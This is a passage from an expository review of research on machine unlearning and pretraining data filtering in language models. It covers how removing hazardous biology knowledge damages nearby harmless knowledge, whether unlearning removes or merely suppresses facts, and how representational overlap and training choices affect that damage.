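MMLU's questions are the same whatever a developer removes, so few of them will be close to any particular forget set. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) wrote new questions for each forget set. They call a harmless question a *knowledge hole* if the original model answers it well and the unlearned model answers it badly. They exclude questions that the forget text could answer, because a developer would expect the model to lose that knowledge.

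They began with *adjacent* questions, which are harmless questions about keywords from the forget text. A language model wrote them without any information about which ones the unlearned model would fail. For example, if a harmful passage described mixing two chemicals, a question might be about mixing ingredients in a kitchen. Another model discarded invalid questions and those the forget text could answer, leaving only 105 of 1,000 for the biology forget set. A language model then graded the answers from 1 to 10, where a 1 usually meant the answer was incomplete or gibberish.

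Ko and colleagues then searched for failures by using reinforcement learning to train a model to write valid questions that the unlearned model would answer as badly as possible. They kept only the questions that earned the maximum reward, which required the unlearned model to answer with gibberish, and removed near-duplicates. They call the remaining questions *latent*.

The table shows the share of answers graded 1 after unlearning. Before unlearning, the share was 0% for adjacent questions and at most 1% for latent ones.

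| Method | Forget set | Adjacent questions | Latent questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | Drugs, weapons and banned substances | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5% → 51.2% |
| Gradient ascent with a drift penalty | Drugs, weapons and banned substances | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5% → 51.6% |
| Negative preference optimization | Drugs, weapons and banned substances | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5% → 53.6% |
| RMU | WMDP biology papers | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5% → 57.4% |

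The paper's two headline figures, 75.2% and 98.7%, come from different methods, models and forget sets. The 98.7% is 74 of 75 questions. It shows that the failures exist, but it is almost no evidence of how often an unlearned model fails, because Ko and colleagues selected those questions for failing. The original model's answers to the same 75 questions averaged a grade of 7.7.

The figures for adjacent questions are real failure rates, since nobody chose those questions for their results. But every question contains or concerns a word from the forget text, so the rates don't apply to harmless questions in general. For RMU, the most relevant result is that the model gave very poor answers to nearly half of the harmless questions near its forget set, while its MMLU score fell by about one point.

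Ko and colleagues say latent questions cover broader, unrelated topics. This is true of three of the four methods, whose latent questions include ones about cooking, folklore and entertainment. After gradient ascent with a drift penalty, which discourages changes to the model's output on retained text, the model answered a question about recognising edible mushrooms by repeating the word "here". But the latent questions for RMU, the fourth method, stayed within virology, vaccines and related research. The 98.7% is therefore evidence only of damage to knowledge close to the target.

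The damage also depended heavily on when unlearning stopped. Ko and colleagues trained the first three models in the table until a grader found no harmful answers on the forget set. In the LLMU run, 4% of those answers were still harmful after 600 steps, and only 0.6% of answers to adjacent questions were very poor. After 740 steps, no harmful answers remained, but 38.5% of answers to adjacent questions were very poor. Nearly all of the measured damage to adjacent knowledge occurred while the last few harmful answers were being removed. A developer might not be able to accept even 4% harmful answers, but results from the final model alone would not show how steep the trade-off was.

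The damage from a single run is also hard to predict. When Ko and colleagues repeated LLMU three times, now changing all of the model's weights, the average grade on adjacent questions fell from 7.3 to 5.2, with a standard deviation of about 2. Three graders agreed closely, so most of the variation probably came from the unlearning.

Adding the failed questions to the retain set didn't reliably help. The share of very poor answers to adjacent questions fell from 38.5% to 8.1% after one round, rose to 65.2% after the next, and fell to 27.6% after the third, even though the retain set contained 100 of the adjacent questions every time. The search also found new failures after every round.

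### Benchmarks with overlapping material

Most unlearning benchmarks use forget and retain questions that are largely unrelated. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) combines them. One of its tests puts a forget question and a harmless question in the same prompt, such as a question about viruses followed by one about Euler's theorem. The developer would want the model to answer the mathematics question as usual.

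Hu and colleagues measured how much of the original model's answer reappeared, in order, in the unlearned model's answer. A score of 1 means all of it did. These are the results after unlearning the WMDP biology and cybersecurity texts from Zephyr-7B:

| Method | Forget questions | Harmless questions alone | Harmless half of a combined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative preference optimization | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
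| Negative preference optimization with a drift penalty | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Gradient ascent with a drift penalty | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| SCRUB | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

Every method kept much less of the answer when the prompt also contained a forget question. Hu and colleagues conclude that unlearning methods perform badly when a prompt mixes the two kinds of knowledge. They are probably right, but the size of the effect is uncertain because they don't report the original model's score on combined prompts. Any model may answer a question more briefly, or in different words, when it has to answer two at once.

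Hu and colleagues also find that simple methods such as gradient ascent often match or beat newer ones. But in these results, the methods that kept the most harmless knowledge also removed the least targeted knowledge. SCRUB ranks first on harmless questions and last on forgetting, while negative preference optimization does the reverse. The ranking might change if every method removed the same amount of targeted knowledge.

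Another test changes the ranking more convincingly. Hu and colleagues replaced one wrong option in ordinary MMLU questions with a term from the forget text. For example, a question about abstract algebra might include the name of a viral enzyme among its options. The correct answer stays the same, and the question arguably becomes easier. Yet RMU fell from the best score of the methods tested, 61.0%, to the worst, 49.7%. Gradient ascent rose slightly, from 57.8% to 58.5%, perhaps because it had made the model less likely to choose the inserted term.

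Algebra and virology share hardly any knowledge, so entanglement in the subject matter is unlikely to explain RMU's fall. More likely, the term triggered the garbled activity that RMU trains the model to produce on hazardous text, and this disrupted the model's processing of the rest of the question. An ordinary MMLU test would not reveal the problem, because it almost never includes such terms outside virology and computer security.

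Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) built RippleBench, a much larger test based on the subject matter of WMDP. They used a language model to name the topic of each biology question, found the Wikipedia articles closest to that topic, and generated five multiple-choice questions from each article, which produced 352,961 questions around 584 topics. Workers on the crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk answered 71–76% of a sample correctly when they had the relevant facts and 46–48% when they didn't, so the questions seem to test those facts.

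All eight unlearning methods tested on Llama-3-8B lowered accuracy, most of all on topics near the target. With ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly as topics became less related to the target. With TAR, a method meant to resist tampering, and with gradient ascent plus a retain term, accuracy stayed low even on distant topics. Earlier work had reported minimal loss on MMLU for these methods.

*ConceptGuard* pairs harmful and harmless uses of the same concept in a benchmark of 2,583 pairs covering 68 concepts, such as cybersecurity and social engineering. It first trained models on both halves of every pair, then tried to unlearn the harmful halves with four methods. It also trained comparison models on the harmless halves alone.

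Gradient ascent with retain training removed both halves almost equally. In the largest model, Qwen-2.5-32B, the similarity between its answers and the reference answers fell from 0.59 to 0.08 for harmful questions and from 0.68 to 0.12 for harmless ones. The final harmless score was far below the 0.39 the model had scored before seeing any of the examples. None of the four methods separated harmful from harmless uses as well as training on the harmless halves alone.

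*ConceptGuard* and *RippleBench* report different findings about what determines the damage. In *ConceptGuard*, the separation between harmful and harmless uses depended more on the concept and the model than on the method. In *RippleBench*, the pattern of damage depended mainly on the method and was nearly identical across models. The evidence for this is limited, because Rinberg and colleagues tested ELM on four families of models but RMU on only two. The benchmarks also measure different things. *RippleBench* tests factual recall with multiple-choice questions, while *ConceptGuard* grades written answers for harm and usefulness, using models that had only just learned the material.

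These benchmarks used models with at most 34 billion weights. They are good evidence that MMLU misses local damage, but they can't establish how much damage the same methods would do to today's largest models.

### Removed and suppressed knowledge

A method can also do little damage because it has removed very little. Knowledge is *removed* if the weights no longer contain it, and *suppressed* if the weights still contain it but the model doesn't use it in its answers. Suppose a method taught a model to give nonsense answers to questions worded like those in WMDP, and changed nothing else. The model would score about 25% on WMDP, and its scores on other benchmarks would stay the same. By the usual measures this would be perfect unlearning, even though the weights would still contain all of the hazardous knowledge.

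In *RippleBench*, accuracy fell much less on questions about the same topics as WMDP, or closely related ones, than on the WMDP questions themselves. Rinberg and colleagues think the unlearning methods suppress particular wordings without changing the underlying concepts. If so, more of the hazardous knowledge may remain than the WMDP score suggests.

A gap between WMDP and its neighbours could mean either shallow removal or good targeting, and accuracy alone can't distinguish them. Wikipedia's facts about a dangerous bacterium include its history and classification, which a precise method should leave intact. Li and colleagues' biology forget set also includes the papers from which experts wrote the WMDP questions, so accuracy should fall most on those questions.

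Li and colleagues tested whether RMU removes knowledge or only hides it by training a simple classifier to find the correct WMDP answers from the unlearned model's internal activity. The classifier did only slightly better than guessing, which they took as evidence that RMU does more than hide the knowledge. But RMU is designed to garble that activity on hazardous text, so the classifier might fail even if the weights still held the information. Li and colleagues also suggest that, because RMU edits only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

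Later analysis also points towards suppression. Dang, Pham and colleagues, in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, show mathematically that RMU's change to the representations makes the model less confident in its next tokens, which can happen without the model losing the underlying information. The inserted terms in BLUR also suggest suppression, since a model that fails an algebra question because of one irrelevant word presumably still has the knowledge needed to solve it.

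The strongest evidence is that further training has often restored knowledge that seemed to be gone. Li and colleagues found this for RMU, and other researchers have since found it for other methods. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* cites several audits with the same conclusion, that a low WMDP score doesn't guarantee that the ability is gone.

A fair comparison of collateral damage therefore has to consider how thoroughly each method removes the knowledge, as well as how far the test score falls. Two methods could both lower the WMDP score to 25% and the MMLU score by one point, even though one erased the knowledge and the other only blocked it. More thorough removal may well do more collateral damage, but comparing WMDP and MMLU scores can't establish that.

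Harmless knowledge may also be suppressed rather than erased. When an RMU model answers a question about vaccines with gibberish, its knowledge of vaccines may still be in the weights. The biology student gets no useful answer either way, but this loss is weak evidence that ordinary and hazardous virology are inseparable, because the method may be blocking both in response to the same words.

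## Whether overlap predicts and causes the damage

If entanglement causes collateral damage, knowledge that overlaps more with the forget set should be damaged more, and reducing the overlap should reduce the damage. Many studies have tested whether damage correlates with overlap. Far fewer have changed the overlap to see whether the damage changes, because that requires control over how a model learns.

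### The entanglement score

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, studied networks that classify small photographs. They took the representation of each training image just before the network's output and calculated an *entanglement score*:

$$\text{ES}=\frac{V_F+V_R}{\tfrac12\left(\|\mu_F-\mu\|^2+\|\mu_R-\mu\|^2\right)}$$

$\mu_F$ and $\mu_R$ are the average representations of the forget and retain sets, and $\mu$ is the average over all images. $V_F$ and $V_R$ are the average squared distances of each set's members from that set's average. The score is high when the two sets are spread out and their averages are close together. If the spread stays the same and the distance from each average to $\mu$ halves, the score quadruples.

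The researchers built forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high scores, unlearned each one, and compared the result with a network trained again without those images. Their measure of success is the product of three terms, one each for the forgotten images, the retained images and new images. Each term is 1 minus the difference in accuracy between the two networks, so a perfect match scores 1. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes:

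| Method | Low overlap | Medium overlap | High overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.944 | 0.928 | 0.759 |
| Further training on the retain set | 0.952 | 0.923 | 0.908 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.941 | 0.920 | 0.800 |
| Random labels | 0.767 | 0.663 | 0.443 |

Every method scored lower as overlap rose, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that entanglement makes unlearning harder. But the untouched network also scored lower, and that drop can't be collateral damage. With high overlap, further training and gradient ascent both brought the network closer to the retrained one. Random labels made the match worse at every overlap level, by 0.18 with low overlap and 0.32 with high overlap, so this is the only method that clearly did more harm as overlap increased.

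The forget sets also differed in how strongly the network had memorised them. *Memorisation* here means the increase in the network's chance of classifying an image correctly when it has trained on that image. It averaged 0.08 in the low-overlap set and 0.39 in the high-overlap set. Since most methods also did worse on memorised images, some of the apparent effect of overlap may come from memorisation.

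### Predicting damage before unlearning

Su and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in language models. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each. They unlearned each of the 100 sets from Llama-3.1-8B and from Qwen2.5-7B, using three methods: gradient ascent, negative preference optimization, and UNDIAL, which trains a model to match an adjusted version of its own predictions.

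On average, perplexity rose most on the forget set, less on other passages about the same subject, and least on passages about other subjects. This order held for both models and all three methods. With gradient ascent on Llama, perplexity rose to 5.20 times its original value on the forget set, 3.80 times on the same subject and 2.42 times on other subjects.

The loss in accuracy shrinks less evenly with distance. With the same model and method, accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget set, 3.6 points on questions about the same subject, and 2.9 points on other subjects. The gradient ascent in this experiment had no retain term, which probably made the damage spread further than it would in practice.

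The forget sets differed in how much harm they did, so Su and colleagues tried to predict the harm in advance. To compare runs that forgot different amounts, they defined a *damage ratio*:

$$\rho=\frac{\log\left(\text{perplexity after}/\text{perplexity before}\right)\ \text{on the other passages}}{\log\left(\text{perplexity after}/\text{perplexity before}\right)\ \text{on the forget set}}$$

The logarithm of perplexity is the average error per token, so $\rho$ is the rise in error on the other passages for each unit of rise on the forget set. Breeders use the same kind of ratio when they divide a correlated response by the response in the selected trait. A value of 0 means no collateral damage, and a value of 1 means that error rose as much on the other passages as on the forget set. For gradient ascent on Llama, the average perplexities give ratios of about 0.81 for the same subject and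 0.54 for other subjects.

The predictor uses 80 features of the texts, such as their length and the variety of their vocabulary. The most informative feature is the distance between the forget set and the passages at risk. A small separate language model turns each passage into a list of 384 numbers, and the distance is calculated between the average lists for the two groups. The damage tends to be smaller when this distance is greater.

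The table gives rank correlations between predicted and actual damage on Llama, for subjects not used to fit the predictor. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictor ranked every case correctly.

| Unlearning method | Distance alone | All features |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| UNDIAL | 0.60 | 0.59 |

These are moderate correlations. Elsewhere in the paper, the figure for UNDIAL is 0.86 to 0.90 across both models, so it is hard to know how well the predictor works. Its success also varies with the unlearning method and the model. On one subject excluded entirely from the predictor's development, the best of three statistical models explained 87% of the variation in damage from UNDIAL on Llama, but only 58% for negative preference optimization. For gradient ascent on Qwen, the three statistical models explained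 75%, 50% and 26%, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which one to trust.

A developer could still use such a tool to decide which forget sets to examine first, since it requires no unlearning runs. But it gives little information about why damage occurs, because the distance measures how similar two texts are without using the model's internals. Unlearning one text may damage the model's knowledge of a similar one because their facts depend on one another, or because ordinary training gave the texts similar representations.

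### Nearby subjects and similar wording

Other studies have also found more damage near the forget set. Xu and colleagues measured distance using the representations of the model they were unlearning. They found that answers to retained questions changed most when the questions were close to the forget set, which agrees with what Dolgova and Stich found for images. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg and colleagues measured the distance between topics. Their model was about equally accurate at every distance before unlearning, so the difficulty of hazardous topics alone doesn't explain the drop in accuracy near them afterwards.

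Questions can be close in form as well as in subject. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) describes earlier work in which unlearning most damaged answers to questions with the same grammatical form as the forgotten ones. Making a model forget when the Renaissance historian Benedetto Varchi was born could affect its answer about when Donald Trump was born. The two men have almost nothing in common, so entangled subject matter can't explain such damage. The unlearning method more likely acted on a representation of the question's form, as in Sondej and Yang's example of Paris and Madrid.

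### Connections among the forgotten facts

Overlap within the forget set can also affect unlearning. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, mapped which names appear together in the seven Harry Potter books and in Wikipedia articles on US senators. The Harry Potter map has 1,296 names and 35,922 links. A question's entanglement score is

$$\sum_{n}\text{freq}(n)\times0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n)}$$

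where $\text{freq}(n)$ is how often the question mentions the name $n$, and $\text{hops}(n)$ is the number of links between that name and the nearest of a few central ones. A central character counts for 1 and a character two links away counts for about 0.72.

Before unlearning, the models were more likely to answer a question correctly if it had a high score, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. Shah and colleagues then tried to remove each subject in two ways. The first method trains the model to give generic continuations in place of specific facts, and it weakened the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33. The second combines gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting on retained text. It reversed the correlation, to between −0.14 and −0.25, so better-connected facts became less likely to survive. The reversal appeared in both subjects and in all four models, which had 2.7 to 13 billion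 weights.

Shah and colleagues suggest that a well-connected fact shares weights with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent updates those weights repeatedly. If they are right, overlap makes forgetting easier when the developer wants to remove all the overlapping facts. However, the map covers only the forgotten subject, so these correlations describe what survives unlearning, not collateral damage. The researchers also reworded questions to change their scores, and recall changed in the direction they had predicted. They regard this as causal evidence, but rewording a question doesn't change the overlap inside the model.

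Another way to predict what will survive unlearning is to trace the pathways a network uses to produce an answer. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (Cheng, 2026) does this before unlearning begins. Examples that are easy to unlearn tend to rely on short pathways in the early and middle layers, while hard ones rely on longer pathways closer to the output. Like the map of names, this method predicts how hard something is to forget, but that difficulty may or may not come with greater damage to everything else.

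### Gradients before and after grokking

The angle between the forget and retain gradients is closer to the cause of damage, because it determines how a small unlearning step affects the retain set. Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, compared this angle in copies of the same image classifiers saved before and after *grokking*, a sudden improvement on new examples long after a network has fitted its training data.

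The cosine between the two gradients fell from 0.999 to 0.426 in a ResNet and from 0.990 to 0.521 in a simpler network. Under Chen and colleagues' theorem, a step of fixed length that leaves the average retain error unchanged can achieve about 4% of the maximum forgetting possible for that length at a cosine of 0.999, and about 90% at 0.426. The representations of the two sets also became less alike. Their *centered kernel alignment*, which measures structural similarity from 0 to 1, fell from 0.459 to 0.129.

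Liang and Li then unlearned 15% of the images in two classes. The table shows the ResNet's accuracy before and after two of the methods they used. Fisher forgetting adds noise to the weights that matter most for the forget set.

| Method and network | Forgotten images | Retained images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, before grokking | 86.3% → 75.6% | 79.3% → 75.2% | 73.7% → 69.7% |
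| Gradient ascent, after grokking | 100% → 70.9% | 100% → 81.0% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| Fisher forgetting, before grokking | 86.3% → 83.6% | 79.3% → 77.1% | 73.7% → 71.8% |
| Fisher forgetting, after grokking | 100% → 80.4% | 100% → 99.4% | 80.7% → 80.9% |

Liang and Li emphasise that the grokked network finished with higher accuracy on retained and new images, but it also started higher. With gradient ascent, it lost 19 points on the retained images, compared with 4 for the earlier network, and it lost more for each point of forgetting. It lost almost nothing on new images. With Fisher forgetting, it forgot much more than the earlier network and lost less accuracy on both sets of images. Lower gradient overlap went with less damage in three of the four comparisons, which is encouraging but less consistent than the final accuracies suggest.

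Grokking took five to six times as much training as stopping early, and it changes much about a network besides its gradients. The evidence on language models is also indirect. Liang and Li couldn't get a whole language model to grok, so they compared facts that one model learned early with facts it learned late. Unlearning the early ones worked better and usually did less damage, but facts that a model learns quickly may simply be easier to unlearn.

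Gradients can also identify damage that removes no knowledge. *Confess What You Know* (2026) considers a developer who tries to make a model forget some text it has memorised and some it has never seen. For a small step of gradient ascent, the rise in retain error is the sum of the contributions from each kind of text. In the experiments, the gradient from the unseen text overlapped far more with the retain gradient and caused most of the damage. All of the damage from the unseen text was avoidable, because the model had no knowledge of that text to remove. A developer could cause the same kind of damage by building a forget set from thousands of virology papers without checking which ones the model had learned.

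### The same facts in different passages

The studies above mostly observe existing overlap. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) varied the overlap by rewriting the training text. They fine-tuned language models on the same 862 facts about 100 invented people, presented in different ways. Overlap in this study means that a fact to forget and a fact to keep appear in the same passage.

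They then tried to remove 100 of the facts, using either gradient ascent or a method that subtracts the weight changes produced by overtraining on the forget set. As unlearning proceeded, they plotted the model's remaining knowledge of the retained facts against its remaining knowledge of the forgotten ones, and scored each run by the area under this curve. A score of 0.5 means both kinds of knowledge disappeared at the same rate, so the unlearning wasn't selective. The ranges in the table cover both methods, each with one or three wordings of every fact in the forget set.

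| Training text | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact on its own | 0.62–0.72 | 0.63–0.67 |
| Many facts woven into one passage | 0.49–0.56 | 0.45–0.52 |
| Many facts in one passage, each in its own sentence | 0.60–0.69 | 0.57–0.61 |

When the training text combined the facts within sentences, the models could hardly forget one without losing the others. Putting each fact in its own sentence restored most of the selectivity, even though the facts still shared a passage. The pattern was less uniform on a second set of facts, about invented authors, where gradient ascent still scored 0.58 after training on passages that combined facts within sentences.

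The score also varied with the number of wordings in the training text. With gradient ascent on Gemma, it was 0.57 when the text stated every fact once, 0.52 when only the facts to forget appeared in three wordings, 0.69 when only the retained facts did, and 0.63 when all of them did. Stating facts in several wordings seems to protect them, whether they are meant to be forgotten or retained.

Because the facts were the same in every version, their logical relationships can't explain these differences. This is good evidence that the way training presents knowledge affects how cleanly a developer can remove it. Wu and colleagues suspect that shared passages lead the model to store the facts about a person together, but they didn't measure overlap inside the network. They also used fine-tuned models and fictional people. A developer can't easily rewrite the text of a full training run, and would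 have to know in advance which facts to keep apart.

### Six models with different degrees of separation

Wybitul and colleagues ran the most direct test so far. They trained six language models, each with 254 million weights, on the same Wikipedia text. One model trained without masking. The others used selective gradient masking, with a few weights reserved for biology, for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps. The researchers kept the reserved weights after training because they were using masking only to separate biology from other subjects, not to remove it.

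To check that the separation had worked, they compared representations of 1,024 test passages from each pair of subject groups. They averaged each passage's final-layer representations over its tokens, scaled the result to length 1, and applied three measures of overlap:

- The *variance entanglement score*, which comes from Zhao and colleagues, compares the spread within each group with the distance between the groups.
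- *Maximum mean discrepancy* transforms the representations so that differences in the shape of the two groups affect their averages, then takes the squared distance between those averages. It can therefore distinguish groups that have the same centre but different shapes.
- The *sliced Wasserstein distance* projects both groups onto 512 random lines. On each line it calculates how far the points of one group would have to move to match the other, and it averages the squared distances.

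More separation means a lower entanglement score but higher values on the other two measures. On all three, biology became more separate from everything else as masking increased, with the biggest jump between 40% and 60% masking. The distance between the retained subjects and adjacent subjects, such as medicine and chemistry, also grew, but only a quarter to a third as much. Wybitul and colleagues think this happened because adjacent articles contain some unlabeled biology.

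They then applied the same three unlearning methods to every model, with the same forget and retain data. The methods were weighted gradient ascent, representation misdirection (RMU), and weight divergence regularization, which trains on the retain set while pushing the weights as far as possible from their original values. The researchers tried four to six settings of each method, with five random seeds per setting. They compared the models at the point where error on biology had risen by 0.4, which corresponds to perplexity rising by about half.

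| Method | Damage to retained subjects, ordinary model compared with the most separated ones | Damage to adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 times as much, with overlapping standard errors | Same order, with overlapping standard errors |
| RMU | About 4 times as much | No clear order |

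For weighted gradient ascent, the damage followed the overlap closely. In both damage and overlap, the three models with at most 40% masking formed one group and the three with at least 60% formed another. If masking had reduced the damage in a way unrelated to overlap, the two would have no particular reason to change at the same point, although some other property could have changed there too.

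Weight divergence regularization gained little from the separation, perhaps because it never uses the biology text and so doesn't specifically target the representations that masking had separated. With RMU, the model with 20% masking was an exception to the trend. It did about as well as the most separated models, even though its biology representations still overlapped heavily with the rest.

The fourfold difference on adjacent subjects under weighted gradient ascent is the most relevant figure for a developer who wants to remove biology while protecting medicine. Under RMU, the curves for the six models largely overlapped. Wybitul and colleagues think RMU did too little damage for the experiment to detect an order among the models, so whether separation helps RMU protect nearby knowledge remains an open question.

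### Other differences between the models

Wybitul and colleagues caution that changing the training procedure may have altered properties of the models other than overlap. One such property could be the location of knowledge in the weights. Masking concentrates biology knowledge in a few weights, which may make it easier to remove whether or not its representations overlap with anything else. The researchers treat location and overlap as separate properties, but their method probably changes both.

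The models may also have differed in how much biology they knew. When Shilov and colleagues used masking throughout training, their model was already much worse at biology before they deleted anything. Wybitul and colleagues measure forgetting from each model's own starting error, but the same rise of 0.4 might represent a different loss of knowledge in a model that knew less to begin with. They tested only one model at each level of masking, so the five random seeds show variation between unlearning runs but not between training runs.

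These problems weaken the case that overlap alone explains the fourfold difference. The evidence that training matters is much less affected, because the six models differed only in their training.

### Implications for the three views

The damage from unlearning differed fourfold between models trained on the same articles, and moving facts into separate sentences made unlearning much more selective. These results are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the pessimistic view, that the damage depends only on what the facts are. A weaker version still stands, because unlearning caused some damage even in the most separated models, and hazardous virology is much harder to separate from ordinary virology than biology is from history.

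The findings of Wybitul and colleagues most strongly support the view that training creates the overlap. Supporters of this view had already shown that training could separate subjects. The new findings add evidence that this separation makes later unlearning less harmful, even with methods that make no use of how the model was trained.

There is also evidence that crude methods cause most of the damage. For the same rise in biology error, RMU damaged retained subjects about a hundred times less than weight divergence regularization did. By this measure, choosing a better method mattered far more than choosing a better-separated model. The comparison probably overstates RMU's advantage, because RMU may suppress knowledge more than it removes it. Still, training a model to forget text it never learned also causes damage, which supports the same view.

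The two views are compatible, because a method can spread damage only through the overlap it acts on. Separating biology from other subjects helped weighted gradient ascent a great deal and weight divergence regularization very little. A developer who can influence training and choose the unlearning method would probably benefit from improving both. A developer with only a finished model can still choose a better method and check that the forget set contains things the model knows.

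## Whether leaving dangerous text out of training avoids the damage

Unlearning starts from a network in which virology and the rest of biology may already share weights. This makes it hard to tell how much of the damage comes from the subject matter and how much from the editing. Data filtering avoids this problem because a model that never trains on the dangerous text never builds the shared structure, so its weights don't need editing afterwards. If a filtered model is still worse at ordinary biology than an unfiltered one, the cause can't be crude editing.

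Dolgova and Stich used a network retrained without the forget set as their standard for unlearning, but such a network can also lack useful knowledge. Filtering experiments measure that loss by comparing the filtered model with one trained on all the data.

Filtering training data can remove useful knowledge in two ways. The filter may discard harmless text, such as a page about hand washing that names a pathogen. It may also discard dangerous text that contains useful information, such as the ordinary cell biology in a virology paper. Better filters can reduce the amount of harmless text discarded, but they can't keep the useful information in a passage that must be removed.

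Filtering can also fail to remove the knowledge if the model works out the missing facts from the remaining text. The same links between subjects would cause both this problem and the damage to other subjects. If training on virology makes a model better at cell biology, training on cell biology probably makes it better at virology. For a single small training step, this follows from the symmetry of the neural tangent kernel, but the kernel is only a rough guide to a whole training run. A subject with few links to others should therefore be hard to reconstruct, and leaving it out should do little damage to the rest.

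### Filtering out hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues had a language model pick keywords from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP biology forget set, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. Their strong filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase that used higher-quality text. Their weak filter was identical in the main phase, but in the final phase a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and removed only 4.96% of that phase's documents. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, and the filtered models trained on a little of the text twice to reach that number. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

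The unfiltered model was trained only until it answered about half of WMDP's biology questions correctly. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered ones did no better than guessing. Filtering also lowered the score on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but by less than Circuit Breakers did.

The filtered models showed no apparent net loss on three tests of language and common sense, or on MMLU without its biology subjects. O'Brien and colleagues scored MMLU's biology questions separately and describe the effects on general performance as minor. Their claim of no degradation applies only to abilities outside biology, but a biology student would want to know how filtering affected the models' abilities in biology.

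Anthropic ran a similar experiment with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained a small language model to score documents for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. They drew the filtered text from a larger pool, which let both models train on the same number of documents. Accuracy on WMDP was 33.7% without filtering and 30.8% with it. They describe this as a reduction of 33%, because guessing scores 25%:

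$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}\approx0.33$$

They found no significant drop in performance on prose, code, mathematics, MMLU as a whole, or MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, although the mathematics results were noisy. They do not say what share of the text they removed, and they describe the model only as medium-sized.

The Anthropic result is encouraging but a mild test. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points better than guessing, and filtering removed 2.9 of those points. Removing a third of such a small amount of knowledge would probably cause little collateral damage. O'Brien and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because their filtered models had no measurable hazardous knowledge left on one form of the test.

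Few public experiments of this kind exist, because each requires training several models from scratch. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, says large companies could easily afford the work but reveal little about their training data. The article quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered hazardous biosecurity text out of the training data for an open-weight model. Without an unfiltered version to compare it with, nobody outside the company can tell how much the filtering reduced the model's knowledge of ordinary biology.

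### Harmless text that the filter discards

Keyword lists flag a lot of harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier cleared about 47% of the documents that their keywords had flagged in the data for the final phase of training. They deliberately erred toward removing too much, and in the weak version of their filter they put cleared documents back to keep the amount of scientific text about the same.

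Chen and colleagues at Anthropic could make their filter more or less aggressive by moving its threshold. When they made it too aggressive, the damage was mainly in chemistry and biology, the harmless subjects closest to the target.

They also found that a classifier's test score poorly predicted how well it would work as a filter. They tried six kinds of classifier and tested all but one on documents written by language models. The best was a large model given written instructions, which scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 means no errors, compared with 0.94 for the small trained model. But when they combined the two into a two-step filter, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the test documents. Estimates of what a filter will remove are therefore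 unreliable until somebody trains a model on the filtered data.

Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping biology. They trained models with 521 million parameters on data filtered in one of two ways, deleting either whole documents or only the medical tokens within them. The filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, the models trained with token filtering were better at predicting biology papers. At least some of the damage from document filtering was therefore avoidable, because it came from deleting harmless passages that shared a document with medical ones.

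In their biggest models, which had 1.8 billion weights, token filtering left a model predicting medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions but showed no noticeable loss on MMLU's biology questions or on subjects further from medicine.

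This is some of the best evidence that a developer can leave out one field and keep a neighbouring one. But Rathi and Radford counted MMLU's virology questions as medicine, which the model was supposed to lose. We therefore can't tell from their result whether ordinary virology would survive the removal of hazardous virology, a much finer division.

Filtering may cause some loss even when it removes only what it should. When Shilov and colleagues left only Wikipedia's biology articles out of training, their model had a 7% compute penalty on adjacent subjects. Better labels wouldn't eliminate that penalty if the model would have learned about medicine from those articles.

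### Working out the missing facts or reading them

The medical exam scores are also evidence about whether models can infer what was filtered out from what they kept. Rathi and Radford's filtered models still knew biology, which medicine depends on heavily, but they couldn't infer enough medicine from it to score much above chance. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues likewise failed to reconstruct hazardous biology from the science they had kept. The French that GPT-2 picked up doesn't contradict this, because the model learned it from stray French phrases that had not been removed from the training text, rather than by inference.

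But models with 1.8 and 6.9 billion parameters reason poorly by current standards. These experiments can't rule out that a much stronger model would infer considerably more from the same text.

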